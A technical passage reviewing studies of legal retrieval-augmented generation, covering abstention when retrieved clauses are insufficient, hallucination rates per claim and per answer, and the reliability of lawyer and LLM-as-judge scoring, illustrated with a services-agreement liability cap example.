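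When the models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct admissions of not knowing fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, a model first answered that it did not know about a new creature, then searched again and based its answer on a passage about a similar one. A second search could help more with the services agreement, where the missing clause exists. In the Minecraft test, the first search had already found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so a second search could add little.

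In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report lower refusal rates on questions from Chinese businesses in six fields, including law. In 227 cases, usually by design, the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of 13 models, but refused to answer in only 42.7% of these cases. Another model refused in 6.6%. Each prompt had about eight instructions on matters such as format and tone, which may have made the models less likely to check whether the passages contained the answer.

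There is little evidence on statutes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), one model correctly refused 54% of the time when it received insufficient text. GPT-4o also refused 13% of the time when it had every document it needed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) points out that almost all legal datasets with checkable answers include the correct answer among the options, so they can't test whether a model refuses when it should.

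### Telling or training a model to refuse

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to refuse to answer when the passages are insufficient. Miao and colleagues compared prompts with and without a rule about handling evidence, and found that the rule was associated with significantly more refusals in only two of the 13 models. This is weak evidence against the remedy, because the rule might concern citations or conflicting sources instead of missing information, and the researchers did not assign the rules at random.

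*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests instructions more directly, on small models. Each question comes with five passages. In one condition, all five look relevant but lack the answer. In another, a plausible wrong answer replaces the correct one in a passage. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), an explicit instruction to refuse worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

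Retrieving clause 14.2 without clause 14.5 falls between these two conditions, because nothing in clause 14.2 is false but it suggests the wrong answer. An instruction to refuse may therefore work well when retrieval fails completely and much less well when it finds only some of the relevant text.

Strict instructions can also cause unnecessary refusals. The prompt in *RefusalBench* (2025) instructs the model to use only the passages and to reply with a refusal code if the passages do not give a complete answer. When Thakur and colleagues tried this prompt on their own questions, models declined many that they could have answered.

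A separate program can instead decide whether to show the answer. Joren and colleagues scored each answer using a label for whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question and the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. They withheld answers that scored below a threshold. The share of correct answers among those shown rose by up to 10%, depending on the model and the questions.

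The remaining option is to train the model on when to refuse. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* uses pairs of responses that rank a refusal above a fluent answer when the relevant passages are missing, and an answer above a refusal when they are present. Thakur and colleagues tested one small model that other researchers had trained to refuse. It correctly declined to answer in 89% of cases, up from 36% before the training, but attempted only 44% of the questions answerable from the documents.

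## Errors that remain when the right passage is retrieved

Suppose the retriever returns clauses 14.2 and 14.5 together, so the model has no reason to refuse. The customer still gets the right answer only if the model reads the exception correctly and adds nothing to it. Current models usually do this when the answer is in one clear passage. In Legal RAG Bench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors on at most five of the 86 questions for which the best embedding model found the gold passage. Models do worse when they have to write a long answer from several judgments or provisions.

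### Answers from the right Canadian judgments

Zhao and colleagues had three models answer their questions on Canadian law under two conditions. In one, the retriever searched the whole collection. In the other, it searched only the documents that experts had marked as relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro then split the answers into claims and checked each claim against the retrieved passages and the expert's answer. In this study, "accuracy" is the share of claims that the expert's answer supports.

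| Model | Supported, marked documents | Supported, whole collection | "Accuracy", marked documents | "Accuracy", whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 77% | 58% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 80% | 74% | 63% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 75% | 71% | 58% | 42% |

Searching the whole collection lowered support by only 2 to 5 points but accuracy by 14 to 16. Support fell less because the software compares each answer with the text the model received, so a faithful summary of a judgment on the wrong legal issue scores as well as a faithful summary of the right judgment. A high support score therefore does not show that the retriever found the right documents.

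The fall in accuracy probably overstates how much less correct the answers became. The experts wrote the reference answers by selecting passages, having Gemini 2.5 Pro draft an answer from them, and then checking and editing the draft. A model that works from the same documents will tend to write something similar, while a sound answer based on other relevant judgments will match the reference less closely.

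A claim can also fail the accuracy check without being false. The experts' answers averaged about 3,900 characters and Qwen's about 14,700, so Qwen made many claims that the experts had no reason to include. Zhao and colleagues read 25 of Qwen's claims that failed the check even with the marked documents. Twenty were too detailed or irrelevant, and only two were hallucinations.

### Where the range of 8% to 29% comes from

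Even with the right documents, the software marked 20% to 25% of claims as unsupported. Zhao and colleagues estimate that between 8% and 29% of claims are hallucinations. The upper figure is the share of Qwen's claims that lacked support when it searched the whole collection, and it treats every one of them as a hallucination. The lower figure allows for the software's mistakes:

$$\text{hallucinated} = \text{share marked unsupported} \times \text{share of those that are real hallucinations}$$

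The second factor comes from two samples of about 25 unsupported claims, which the researchers sorted by hand. Real hallucinations made up about 58% of the sample from Gemma, which wrote from the marked documents, and 40% of the sample from Gemini, which wrote after a search of the whole collection. The 8% appears to be 40% of 20%, which multiplies the hallucination rate in Gemini's sample by Gemma's share of unsupported claims. Using each system's own figures gives about 12% for Gemma and 9% for Gemini.

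Samples this small leave a lot of room for chance. Ten hallucinations in 25 claims are compatible with a true share of anywhere from 23% to 59%, which would put Gemini's rate between 5% and 14%. The method also misses any misreading that the software accepted as supported. (The paper's abstract describes the whole range as the share of claims without support in the retrieved documents, but that share was 20% to 29%.)

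### Misreading a judgment

Several answers that Magesh and colleagues collected from commercial tools reverse the holding (the point that the court decided) even though the model had the right case. Westlaw's tool stated that a lender's receipt of the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as the return of part of the loan money. It cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite.

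Some answers reverse a holding by attributing the lower court's decision to the appeal court. Appeal judgments usually describe that decision before they overturn it. In *Chizmar v. Mackie*, the Supreme Court of Alaska reversed a trial judge who had refused damages for emotional harm after a misdiagnosis, but Westlaw's tool presented the trial judge's view as the Supreme Court's. Splitting a judgment badly could produce the same error, because a short passage from the early part may not show that the appeal succeeded.

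Models also confuse what a party said with what the court decided. Westlaw's tool answered that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the things they created in the online game Second Life. The cited passage only describes an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

The third kind of error is to state an overruled rule as current law. Lexis+ AI wrote that police may search a car for identity documents when the driver produces none, a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* The tool had found the right case but still gave the wrong rule.

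The closest example to the customer's problem is an answer from Ask Practical Law AI about the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The answer was that people under a domestic violence restraining order can be barred from buying a gun. The article it cited gives a federal ban on possessing a gun, followed by "However" and the Fifth Circuit's holding that the ban was unconstitutional. (The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, after the test.) The answer included the rule but omitted the exception, just as a model might report clause 14.2 and omit clause 14.5.

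Magesh and colleagues judged that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool, 49% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. Given how often each tool hallucinated, that is about 20%, 8% and 5% of all questions. The order was reversed for poor retrieval, which contributed to 20% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and 47% of those from Lexis+ AI. Better retrieval alone would probably have reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool only slightly. These shares are uncertain because the tools list the documents they retrieved but not the passages the model received. Some apparent reasoning errors may be cases where the tool found the right document but gave the model the wrong passage from it.

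Newer models still make similar mistakes. Among the unsupported claims that Zhao and colleagues sorted, one presented a minority opinion in the Canadian case *Vavilov* as binding law. Another shortened "must do so if requested" to "must do so". A third stated the opposite of a rule on lawyer-client confidentiality that the cited document set out explicitly. That document was very long and came first in the prompt.

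*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal software agents, has a separate category for answers that omit a decisive exception, such as an analysis of liability for breach that leaves out force majeure. Other categories cover answers that misstate one of a rule's conditions and answers that give a rule the wrong consequence. Even with both clauses of the services agreement in the prompt, a model could make any of these errors by ignoring clause 14.5, claiming that the exception applies only if the supplier was negligent, or reporting that clause 14.5 sets a higher cap.

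One remedy is to make the model state how the rules relate before it applies them. *LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first has the model write out the controlling provisions and mark which is the general rule and which is the exception. The model then lists the facts before judging each possible answer. The prompt also includes a warning that a clause of the form "does not affect the validity of" limits a rule and does not make anything invalid.

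The system retrieves provisions through a map of China's Civil Code that legal experts took seven months to build. With a small model, it got 40.5% of civil law questions from the national judicial exam exactly right, more than the other retrieval and reasoning methods that Chen and colleagues tried with the same model. This score gives no credit for choosing only some of the correct options, and it doesn't show whether errors came from misreading the provisions or from failing to retrieve the right ones.

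### Adding to the text

A model can read every sentence correctly and still add something the text does not say. *Know Your Limits* (2026) examines whether models can tell if a conclusion follows from a legal text. Every model's most common error was to accept a conclusion that the text left open. Human annotators also disagreed mostly about whether a conclusion followed or was left open, so part of the difficulty is deciding what a reader may assume. Software that applied formal logic tended to make the opposite error, treating conclusions as open because a premise was not spelled out.

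In an answer about someone who had taken sick leave for burnout, Zhao and colleagues found that the model had assumed the burnout amounted to a mental disability. The user had not said this, and it could change the person's rights. A model could similarly assume that the customer's "My records have leaked" describes a "Data Breach" as the agreement defines it. It may not, and the customer's lawyer might have to argue the point.

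Models can also attribute statements to a passage that does not contain them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) includes citations to the right case but the wrong page. One was meant to support the sentence that a plaintiff must prove age was the "but-for" cause of a dismissal. GPT-5 accepted the wrong page and wrote that the text there "expressly states" this holding. The rule probably came from its training data, since the case is a well-known Supreme Court decision.

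### Eight systems on the GDPR and a civil code

In their benchmark, Das and colleagues tested a design very close to the one described at the start, with 600-token windows that each repeat 120 tokens of the previous one. They preferred fixed windows because the articles of the two laws vary so much in length. Each system retrieved ten windows, or about 6,000 tokens, which would cover a tenth of the services agreement.

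GPT-4 generated 317 question-answer pairs from the text of the laws, 149 in English on the GDPR and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code, and a legal expert checked them. Pairing two retrievers (keyword and dense) with four language models gave eight systems, or 16 combinations of system and law. The table uses the rates in the follow-up paper by Das and colleagues. A claim counts as hallucinated here if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it.

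| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claims hallucinated | GDPR: answers affected | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: claims hallucinated | Civil code: answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| Keyword, Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| Keyword, GPT-4o | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
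| Keyword, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Dense, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| Dense, Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Dense, GPT-4o | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Dense, GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |

GPT-5 added much more of its own when the retriever found less. On the GDPR, keyword retrieval returned passages that supported 86% of the content of the reference answers, and about 3% of GPT-5's claims had no support in them. With dense retrieval the passages supported only 65%, and 14% of its claims had no support. (The benchmark paper also prints a score that would put the 3% at 9%, but the equivalent scores for the other 15 combinations agree to within a point, so it is probably a misprint.)

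More than half of the unsupported claims GPT-5 made with dense retrieval matched the reference answer, so it was filling gaps with what it had learned about a famous regulation. It could not do this reliably for a private contract.

In the figures reported by Das and colleagues, questions in the style of a citizen led to a lower share of answers with hallucinations than those in the style of a legal expert in 12 of the 16 combinations. The large exceptions were the two weaker models with keyword retrieval on the civil code. Llama, for example, hallucinated in 80% of its answers to citizen-style questions and 26% of its answers to expert-style questions. The citizen-style questions mostly asked for a single fact, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing. Das and colleagues conclude that expert-style questions generally led to fewer hallucinations than those in the style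 of a civil officer or a citizen, but their figures do not support this for citizens.

In the follow-up, six of the systems also answered 142 new questions that an outside legal expert wrote by hand. GPT-5 with keyword retrieval had been the best system on the civil code, with 8.3% of answers affected. On the new questions its rate was 33.8%, the same as Llama's with dense retrieval, while GPT-4o stayed below 10% with either retriever. This result is a clear exception to the consistency in rankings that Das and colleagues report between the two sets. The 8% at the bottom of their range therefore seems to depend heavily on questions that GPT-4 wrote from the text of the law.

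### From the rate per claim to the rate per answer

A system can hallucinate in very few of its claims and still put a hallucination in many of its answers. If each claim has probability $p$ of being hallucinated, independently of the others, an answer with $m$ claims contains at least one hallucination with probability

$$P = 1-(1-p)^m$$

For GPT-5 with keyword retrieval on the GDPR, $p$ is 1.5% and $m$ is about 18, so

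$$P = 1 - 0.985^{18} \approx 24\%$$

The observed rate was 20.1%, or 30 of 149 answers. The formula overestimates this rate because hallucinations are not independent. Of the 30 affected answers, 15 contained one hallucinated claim, 11 contained two, three contained three and one contained five. If these 51 claims had been spread randomly across the answers, about 43 answers would have contained at least one. Long answers probably contained a disproportionate number of them, since some were far longer than average.

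The 51 claims are also about 1.9% of all claims, not the published 1.5%. The published figure appears to be an average of the rates for individual answers, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. With 1.9%, the formula would predict 29%.

The hallucination rate per claim and the rate per answer can rank systems differently. On the GDPR, GPT-4o with dense retrieval hallucinated in 3.0% of its claims, twice the rate of GPT-5 with keyword retrieval. But GPT-4o's answers averaged only seven claims, and the share of answers with a hallucination was 20.1% for both systems, though GPT-5's answers contained more information.

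Shortening answers is therefore an easy way to reduce the risk. At 1.5% per claim, a three-claim answer about the liability cap would contain a hallucination about 4% of the time. For an 18-claim answer to stay below 5%, the rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.3%.

### False claims that a retrieved passage supports

These hallucination rates leave out false claims that a retrieved passage supports. Ru and colleagues count those claims as noise sensitivity instead. The false answer that the cap covers data breaches can therefore be left out of the hallucination rate even when the system has retrieved both clauses.

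Across all the systems, the excluded group made up 19% to 49% of claims. These claims were absent from the reference answer but had support in a relevant passage, meaning one that supports at least part of the reference answer. Far fewer claims, at most 14.5%, relied on an irrelevant passage. So when a model's answer includes a claim that the reference answer lacks, the claim usually comes from a relevant passage.

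Many of these claims are probably true, but the published figures do not give the number of false ones. For GPT-5 with keyword retrieval on the GDPR, the excluded group is 47.5% of claims, about 32 times as large as the group counted as hallucinated. Even if only one in 32 of the excluded claims were false, the hallucination rate would leave out as many false claims as there are counted hallucinations.

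### Why the strict rate can be higher

The follow-up paper's strict rate counts only contradicted claims, so it should never exceed the ordinary rate. Yet the strict share of affected answers is higher in five of the 16 combinations:

| System | Law | Answers affected, ordinary rate | Answers affected, strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, Mixtral 8x7B | GDPR | 20.1% | 20.8% |
| Keyword, GPT-4o | Civil code | 15.5% | 20.8% |
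| Keyword, GPT-5 | Civil code | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| Dense, Mixtral 8x7B | Civil code | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| Dense, GPT-4o | Civil code | 9.5% | 14.8% |

The same thing happened in five of 12 combinations on the expert's own questions, so it is unlikely to be a misprint. It probably happens because the two rates rest on different comparisons. The ordinary rate leaves out any claim that a retrieved passage supports. The strict rate seems to include such a claim if the reference answer or another passage contradicts it. For example, the claim "The cap covers data breaches" would raise the strict rate, because clause 14.5 contradicts it, but not the ordinary rate, because clause 14.2 seems to support it. The software is also poor at recognising contradictions, so its mistakes could explain part of the gap.

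If the two rates count different failures, the share of answers with either failure lies between the higher rate and the sum of the two, and the strict rate does not measure the serious part of the ordinary one. For GPT-5 with keyword retrieval on the civil code, that share is between 17% and 25%, not 8%. Taking the contradiction labels at face value, every system had a failure in at least about 15% of its answers on each law.

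### Questions with a false premise

Some questions contain a false premise that the model has to correct before it can answer. Das and colleagues give the example of asking how the GDPR requires companies to submit their safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a model that accepts the premise has to invent the details.

The benchmark has only 13 such questions, eight on the GDPR and five on the civil code, so a single civil code answer changes a result by 20 percentage points. With keyword retrieval, Mixtral hallucinated in all five civil code answers, while GPT-5 hallucinated in none of its 13 answers. Das and colleagues call these results preliminary.

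The expert's set is more informative, with 26 false-premise questions on the GDPR and, judging by the percentages, 31 on the civil code. GPT-5 with keyword retrieval hallucinated in 18 of its 57 answers to these questions, or 32%. At that rate, it would have had less than a 1% chance of answering the first 13 questions without hallucinating, as it did, so the expert's questions were probably harder. Across the six systems, about 30% of answers to false-premise questions contained a hallucinated claim, compared with 19% of answers to general research questions. The false-premise rate was higher in 10 of the 12 combinations of system and law.

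Magesh and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from their 22 false-premise questions. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the false premise, while Ask Practical Law AI mostly refused to answer. Agreeing with the user's mistake contributed to at most 6% of any legal tool's hallucinated answers. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, for example, Lexis+ AI replied that negligence is not enough and cited cases to that effect.

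The scoring may explain some of the difference, since Magesh and colleagues accepted a reply that the tool had found no relevant sources. The questions also differ. Some of theirs have premises that are easy to doubt, such as the theft of sunlight, while a registry for data protection safeguards sounds like something the GDPR might well require.

Taranukhin and Shwartz would require an answer to correct a user's false premise as well as avoid false statements. In one of their examples, a user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, when she joined the majority. A refusal to discuss the case without a citation contains nothing false, but they mark it as a failure because it leaves the user's mistake in place. Their example of a good answer corrects the premise and names the four justices who dissented.

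A customer might ask of the services agreement, "How much higher is the cap for data breaches?" Clause 14.5 contains the answer, and a retriever could easily rank it first. But the question assumes that the agreement has a second cap, as many do. This agreement sets no cap for data breaches, so the model has to contradict the customer to answer correctly.

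## How reliable human and automated scoring is

Many of the answers behind the published rates were harder to score than "the cap for data breaches is 5 million", which anyone who has read clause 14.5 can mark as false. Magesh and colleagues labelled the answers in their study by hand, while Das and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and Butler and Butler used language models for most of the scoring. Both people and models make scoring mistakes, and when few answers fail, a small share of mistakes can change the failure rate a lot.

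### Agreement between annotators

To test their labels, Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person label 48 of the answers, drawn at random from each system and type of question. This person worked only from the written criteria and never saw or discussed the first labels. The two sets of labels (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) matched for 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%).

Two people would sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

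$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if each person handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, which implies that

$$P_e = \frac{P_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.854 - 0.77}{0.23} \approx 37\%$$

The labellers' agreement was therefore 77% of the way from chance to perfect, a kappa of 0.77. This is good evidence that a stranger can apply the written criteria. With only 48 answers, the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from 73% to 93%, which would put kappa between about 0.57 and 0.89. The labellers could also agree on a wrong label, for example if both overlooked the same overruled case.

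The direction of the seven disagreements matters more for the hallucination rate than their number. They make up 15% of the sample, almost as much as the 17% hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI. The published rates could be much too low if the fourth labeller was stricter every time, but they would hardly change if the disagreements went both ways. Magesh and colleagues later rechecked every hallucination label, and the results were nearly identical. For example, the accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI rose from 19% to 20%.

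Agreement between experts seems to depend a good deal on how narrow the question is. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax-law experts read the same 20 Italian judgments, and their lists of which citations mattered to an issue matched almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 97.1%. The experts in *LEXam* (2025), who marked law exam answers from 0 to 10, differed by nearly two points on average. Experience does not guarantee agreement either, since senior lawyers in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) were slightly less consistent with one another than junior lawyers when they looked for issues in contracts. It is probably safer to ask a lawyer whether a specific clause supports a claim than to ask how good the answer is.

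### Agreement on rare failures

Kappa can look poor when failures are rare. Suppose two lawyers each mark five of 100 answers as hallucinated, and three of those are the same answers. They agree on 96 answers, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.58. If each had marked half the answers as hallucinated, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92.

Piccioli and colleagues therefore prefer another measure, Gwet's AC2, which would be 0.96 in this example. But the low kappa does reflect a real problem, because the lawyers agreed on only three of the seven answers that at least one of them flagged. A study of fabrication is mainly about those seven answers. Publishing the counts lets readers see this disagreement without choosing between the two measures.

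### Settling disagreements without hiding them

Piccioli and colleagues dealt with many disagreements before the test by having their experts discuss ten judgments together, annotate ten more separately, compare results and rewrite the guidelines. The two experts then annotated the 20 test judgments independently. One found 47 legal issues, and the other found 37 of those 47.

For their main results, the researchers scored their model against each expert's list separately. It found 60% of the first expert's issues and 76% of the second's, so the model's apparent error depends heavily on whose list counts as correct.

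A test on the services agreement could do the same. Suppose one lawyer's labels give a hallucination rate of 8%, another's give 13%, and a third lawyer resolves their disagreements, which gives 10%. Publishing all three figures takes no extra work, and publishing only the 10% would suggest more certainty than the lawyers had. Das and colleagues could not report such a range because only one expert validated their claims.

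### Software that checks claims

Das and colleagues did test their scoring software, RefChecker, against that expert. They report that 98% of the claims it extracted on the GDPR and 98.7% on the civil code were valid. These figures may be too high, because they leave out 117 claims. Elsewhere in the paper, they count 838 valid claims out of 968, which is 87%. The percentages also don't account for claims that the software failed to extract. If it missed a false claim in an answer, such as "the cap covers data breaches", no later check could find the error.

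The software was reasonably good at recognising when the retrieved text supported a valid claim, with F1 scores of 79% and 86%, but very poor at recognising when the text contradicted one. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted, according to the expert | 7 | 24 |
| Contradicted, according to the software | about 38 | about 33 |
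| Marked as contradicted by both | 1 | 8 |
| F1 for contradictions | 4.4% | 28.1% |

Seven cases are too few to say how many contradictions the software misses on the GDPR. The evidence of false alarms is firmer, since about 37 of the 38 contradictions it flagged were wrong. On the civil code, the totals of 33 and 24 are fairly close only because the false alarms roughly offset the misses, so a nearly correct rate doesn't mean that most of the labels behind it are correct.

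If claims are judged only by whether the text supports them, RefChecker wrongly flagged 27% of the supported claims on the GDPR and 18% on the civil code. It also passed about a quarter of the unsupported claims. RefChecker ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might well do better.

### Language models as judges of legal answers

A language model can also grade whole answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Butler and Butler report that their judge, GPT-5.2, was 99% accurate, which they attribute to a clear rubric and simple yes-or-no questions. When failures are rare, however, a judge can miss many of them and still have high accuracy. The judge marked 51 of the 600 answers in their test as unsupported, so if those labels are taken as correct, a judge that passed every answer would have been 91.5% accurate.

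If the 99% figure is right, the judge made about six mistakes on support across all 600 answers. This is far too few to explain the large gaps between embedding models, but could matter for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave only four to eight unsupported answers per system. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the models tested. It marked its own answers as unsupported about twice as often as Gemini's, so any bias towards its own answers would have made the gap between them look smaller than it was.

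Zhao and colleagues repeated their scoring with two other model judges, whose labels for individual claims correlated with the main judge's at 0.68 and 0.73. For example, if two judges each label 22% of claims as unsupported and their labels correlate at 0.7, they disagree on about 10% of all claims, and each labels as supported nearly a quarter of the claims that the other flags.

Models can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test on tasks for magistrates, four model judges ranked the competing systems almost identically. This agreement supports the ranking, but all four could still make the same error, such as reading clause 14.2 as a flat cap.

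Comparisons with lawyers have had mixed results:

- In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 cases that a model had judged. Kappa was 0.45 on the one yes-or-no style measure, and correlations on the other four ranged from 0.45 to 0.77.
- *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between several models and one expert. The models were inconsistent on the same document, and 30 documents were too few for reliable figures.
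- With 50 questions on Bengali law, *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) found that a lawyer and a model judge agreed on the worst system but not on the best.
- *LEXam* combined several model judges. The combined mark was closer than one expert's to the average of the other two experts on 36 of 50 answers, and it passed the same test against each of the others. Averaging removes extreme marks, which helps on a test like this.

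The closest study to the customer's problem is about contracts. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review an answer, then had a model follow the same steps. The model split each answer into single points, labelled each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and listed important omissions. Its relevance scores, which count both omissions and irrelevant points, correlated with lawyers' scores at only 0.37 on one set of questions and 0.35 on the other, though the other automatic methods did worse. Because so few of the original answers were wrong, the researchers wrote 20 faulty ones by hand for one of the sets. These planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

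They also found that some off-the-shelf judges scored well on a simple accuracy measure by giving almost every answer a nearly perfect mark. Such a judge would not help identify the one answer that misses clause 14.5.

### How a judge's mistakes distort a low rate

Overall accuracy merges two separate properties of a judge into one number. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. Missed failures lower the measured failure rate, and false alarms raise it.

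The distortion is relatively larger when failures are rare. Take 1,000 answers of which 50 are false, and a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It catches 40 of the 50 false answers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, or about 48. The reported rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 8.75\%$$

More than half of the flagged answers are sound. The same judge would give these results at other true rates:

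| True failure rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

The judge's errors can make retrieval look less effective than it is. If retrieval cut false answers from 5% to 1%, a reduction of four-fifths, the rate measured by the judge would fall from 8.75% to 5.75%, or by about a third.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

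$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the example, this gives $(0.0875 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.0375/0.75 = 5\%$. Testers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that the judge and people have both labelled.

### When the correction breaks down

The formula works only if the judge does better than guessing. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero, and if they add up to only slightly more, small errors in the numerator become large errors in the result. With a denominator of 0.2, for instance, a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a five-point error in the result.

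A low reported rate can also produce an impossible corrected rate, such as −2.7% if the judge in the example reported 3%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no failures, and concludes that such a result sets no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the answers. It adds that testers must measure sensitivity on the same unit as the rate, so a sensitivity for single claims cannot correct a rate for whole answers.

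The error rates may not carry over from one set of answers to another. In the validation by Das and colleagues, RefChecker flagged 18% of the supported claims on the civil code as unsupported. At that rate, it should flag at least 18% of any system's claims, yet in the benchmark it flagged only 1.9% of those from GPT-5 with keyword retrieval. The formula would turn that 1.9% into an impossible rate of about −29%. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a claim in the benchmark passes if any one of ten passages supports it, which makes false alarms rarer and misses more common.

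Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of false answers changes, provided that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a comparison between models can be badly wrong when the error rates also depend on which model wrote the answer. One judge could barely distinguish right from wrong in one model's biology answers but did much better with another's. In his tests, correcting both models' results with the same error rates could indicate with high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

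Suppose a short-answer system and a long-answer system both fail 5% of the time. The judge detects 80% of failures in each, but its specificity is 95% on short answers and 90% on long ones. The measured failure rates are then 8.75% and 13.5%. Correcting both with the judge's error rates on short answers gives 5% and 11.3%, which makes the apparent difference larger even though the true rates are equal. A comparison of closed-book and retrieval-based answers therefore needs a human-labelled sample from each.

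Uncertainty about the judge's error rates can also make the corrected figure less precise than the human labels alone. Suppose the judge from the first example scores 1,000 answers, and lawyers label a separate random sample of 250 that the judge also scores. With a true rate of 5%, the margins of error are roughly as follows:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Judge's rate, corrected | ±4.5 points |
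| Lawyers' 250 labels alone | ±2.7 points |
| Lawyers' labels, adjusted with the judge's scores | ±2.3 points |

The last row uses PPI++, which starts from the lawyers' rate and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets of answers. Fiedler found it more stable than the older correction. In this example, it is also the only method where using the judge helps, and it helps only slightly.

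### What expert checking costs

Model judges are attractive because expert time is expensive. Zhao and colleagues paid law students 20 Canadian dollars an hour and a paralegal 40, and spent about 6,000 dollars in all on data collection and manual evaluation. Checking the retrieved documents took their experts over an hour per question, several times as long as writing an answer.

That hour covered the results of three retrieval methods, so checking one system would take less time, and the researchers did not run a controlled comparison. Still, checking all 532 questions this way would have cost over 10,600 dollars at the students' rate, well above the whole budget. A practising lawyer would charge far more. Zhao and colleagues warn of "verification debt", in which the time a tool saves in writing an answer goes into checking it.

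Software is much cheaper than scoring by hand. Piccioli and colleagues paid about 1,150 US dollars to have a model extract issues and citations from 328,605 judgments, or about a third of a cent each. Magesh and colleagues nevertheless scored by hand, despite the cost, rather than let legal tools check themselves, because deciding whether an authority supports a statement requires legal judgment.

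### Dividing the work between models and lawyers

Software should first look up every citation and quotation. Piccioli and colleagues built a filter that compares each citation a model extracts with the text of the judgment. It removed 29 of 31 fabricated references and seven of 233 valid ones. The two fabrications it missed had a number and year that appeared in the judgment but named the wrong court.

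For published law, the result also depends on the database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that gaps in coverage raise the reported hallucination rate, because the software counts a real case as invented if it cannot find it. This problem does not arise with the services agreement, because the file contains every clause. However, the lookup still does not show whether clause 14.2 supports the answer that cites it.

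A model judge can then sort the answers, with the whole agreement in its prompt rather than only the retrieved passages. The judge should preferably come from a different developer than the model that wrote the answers. Enguehard and colleagues used one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write answers and another to grade them, to avoid a bias towards the judge's own answers, but two versions of one model may miss the same errors.

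Lawyers should check every answer that the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. Enguehard and colleagues also propose using a judge to select answers for review, to save lawyers' time. Only the random sample can reveal what the judge misses. Lawyers should receive the two groups mixed and without the judge's labels, so that the flags do not influence them. Two lawyers should label some of the answers independently, to measure their agreement.

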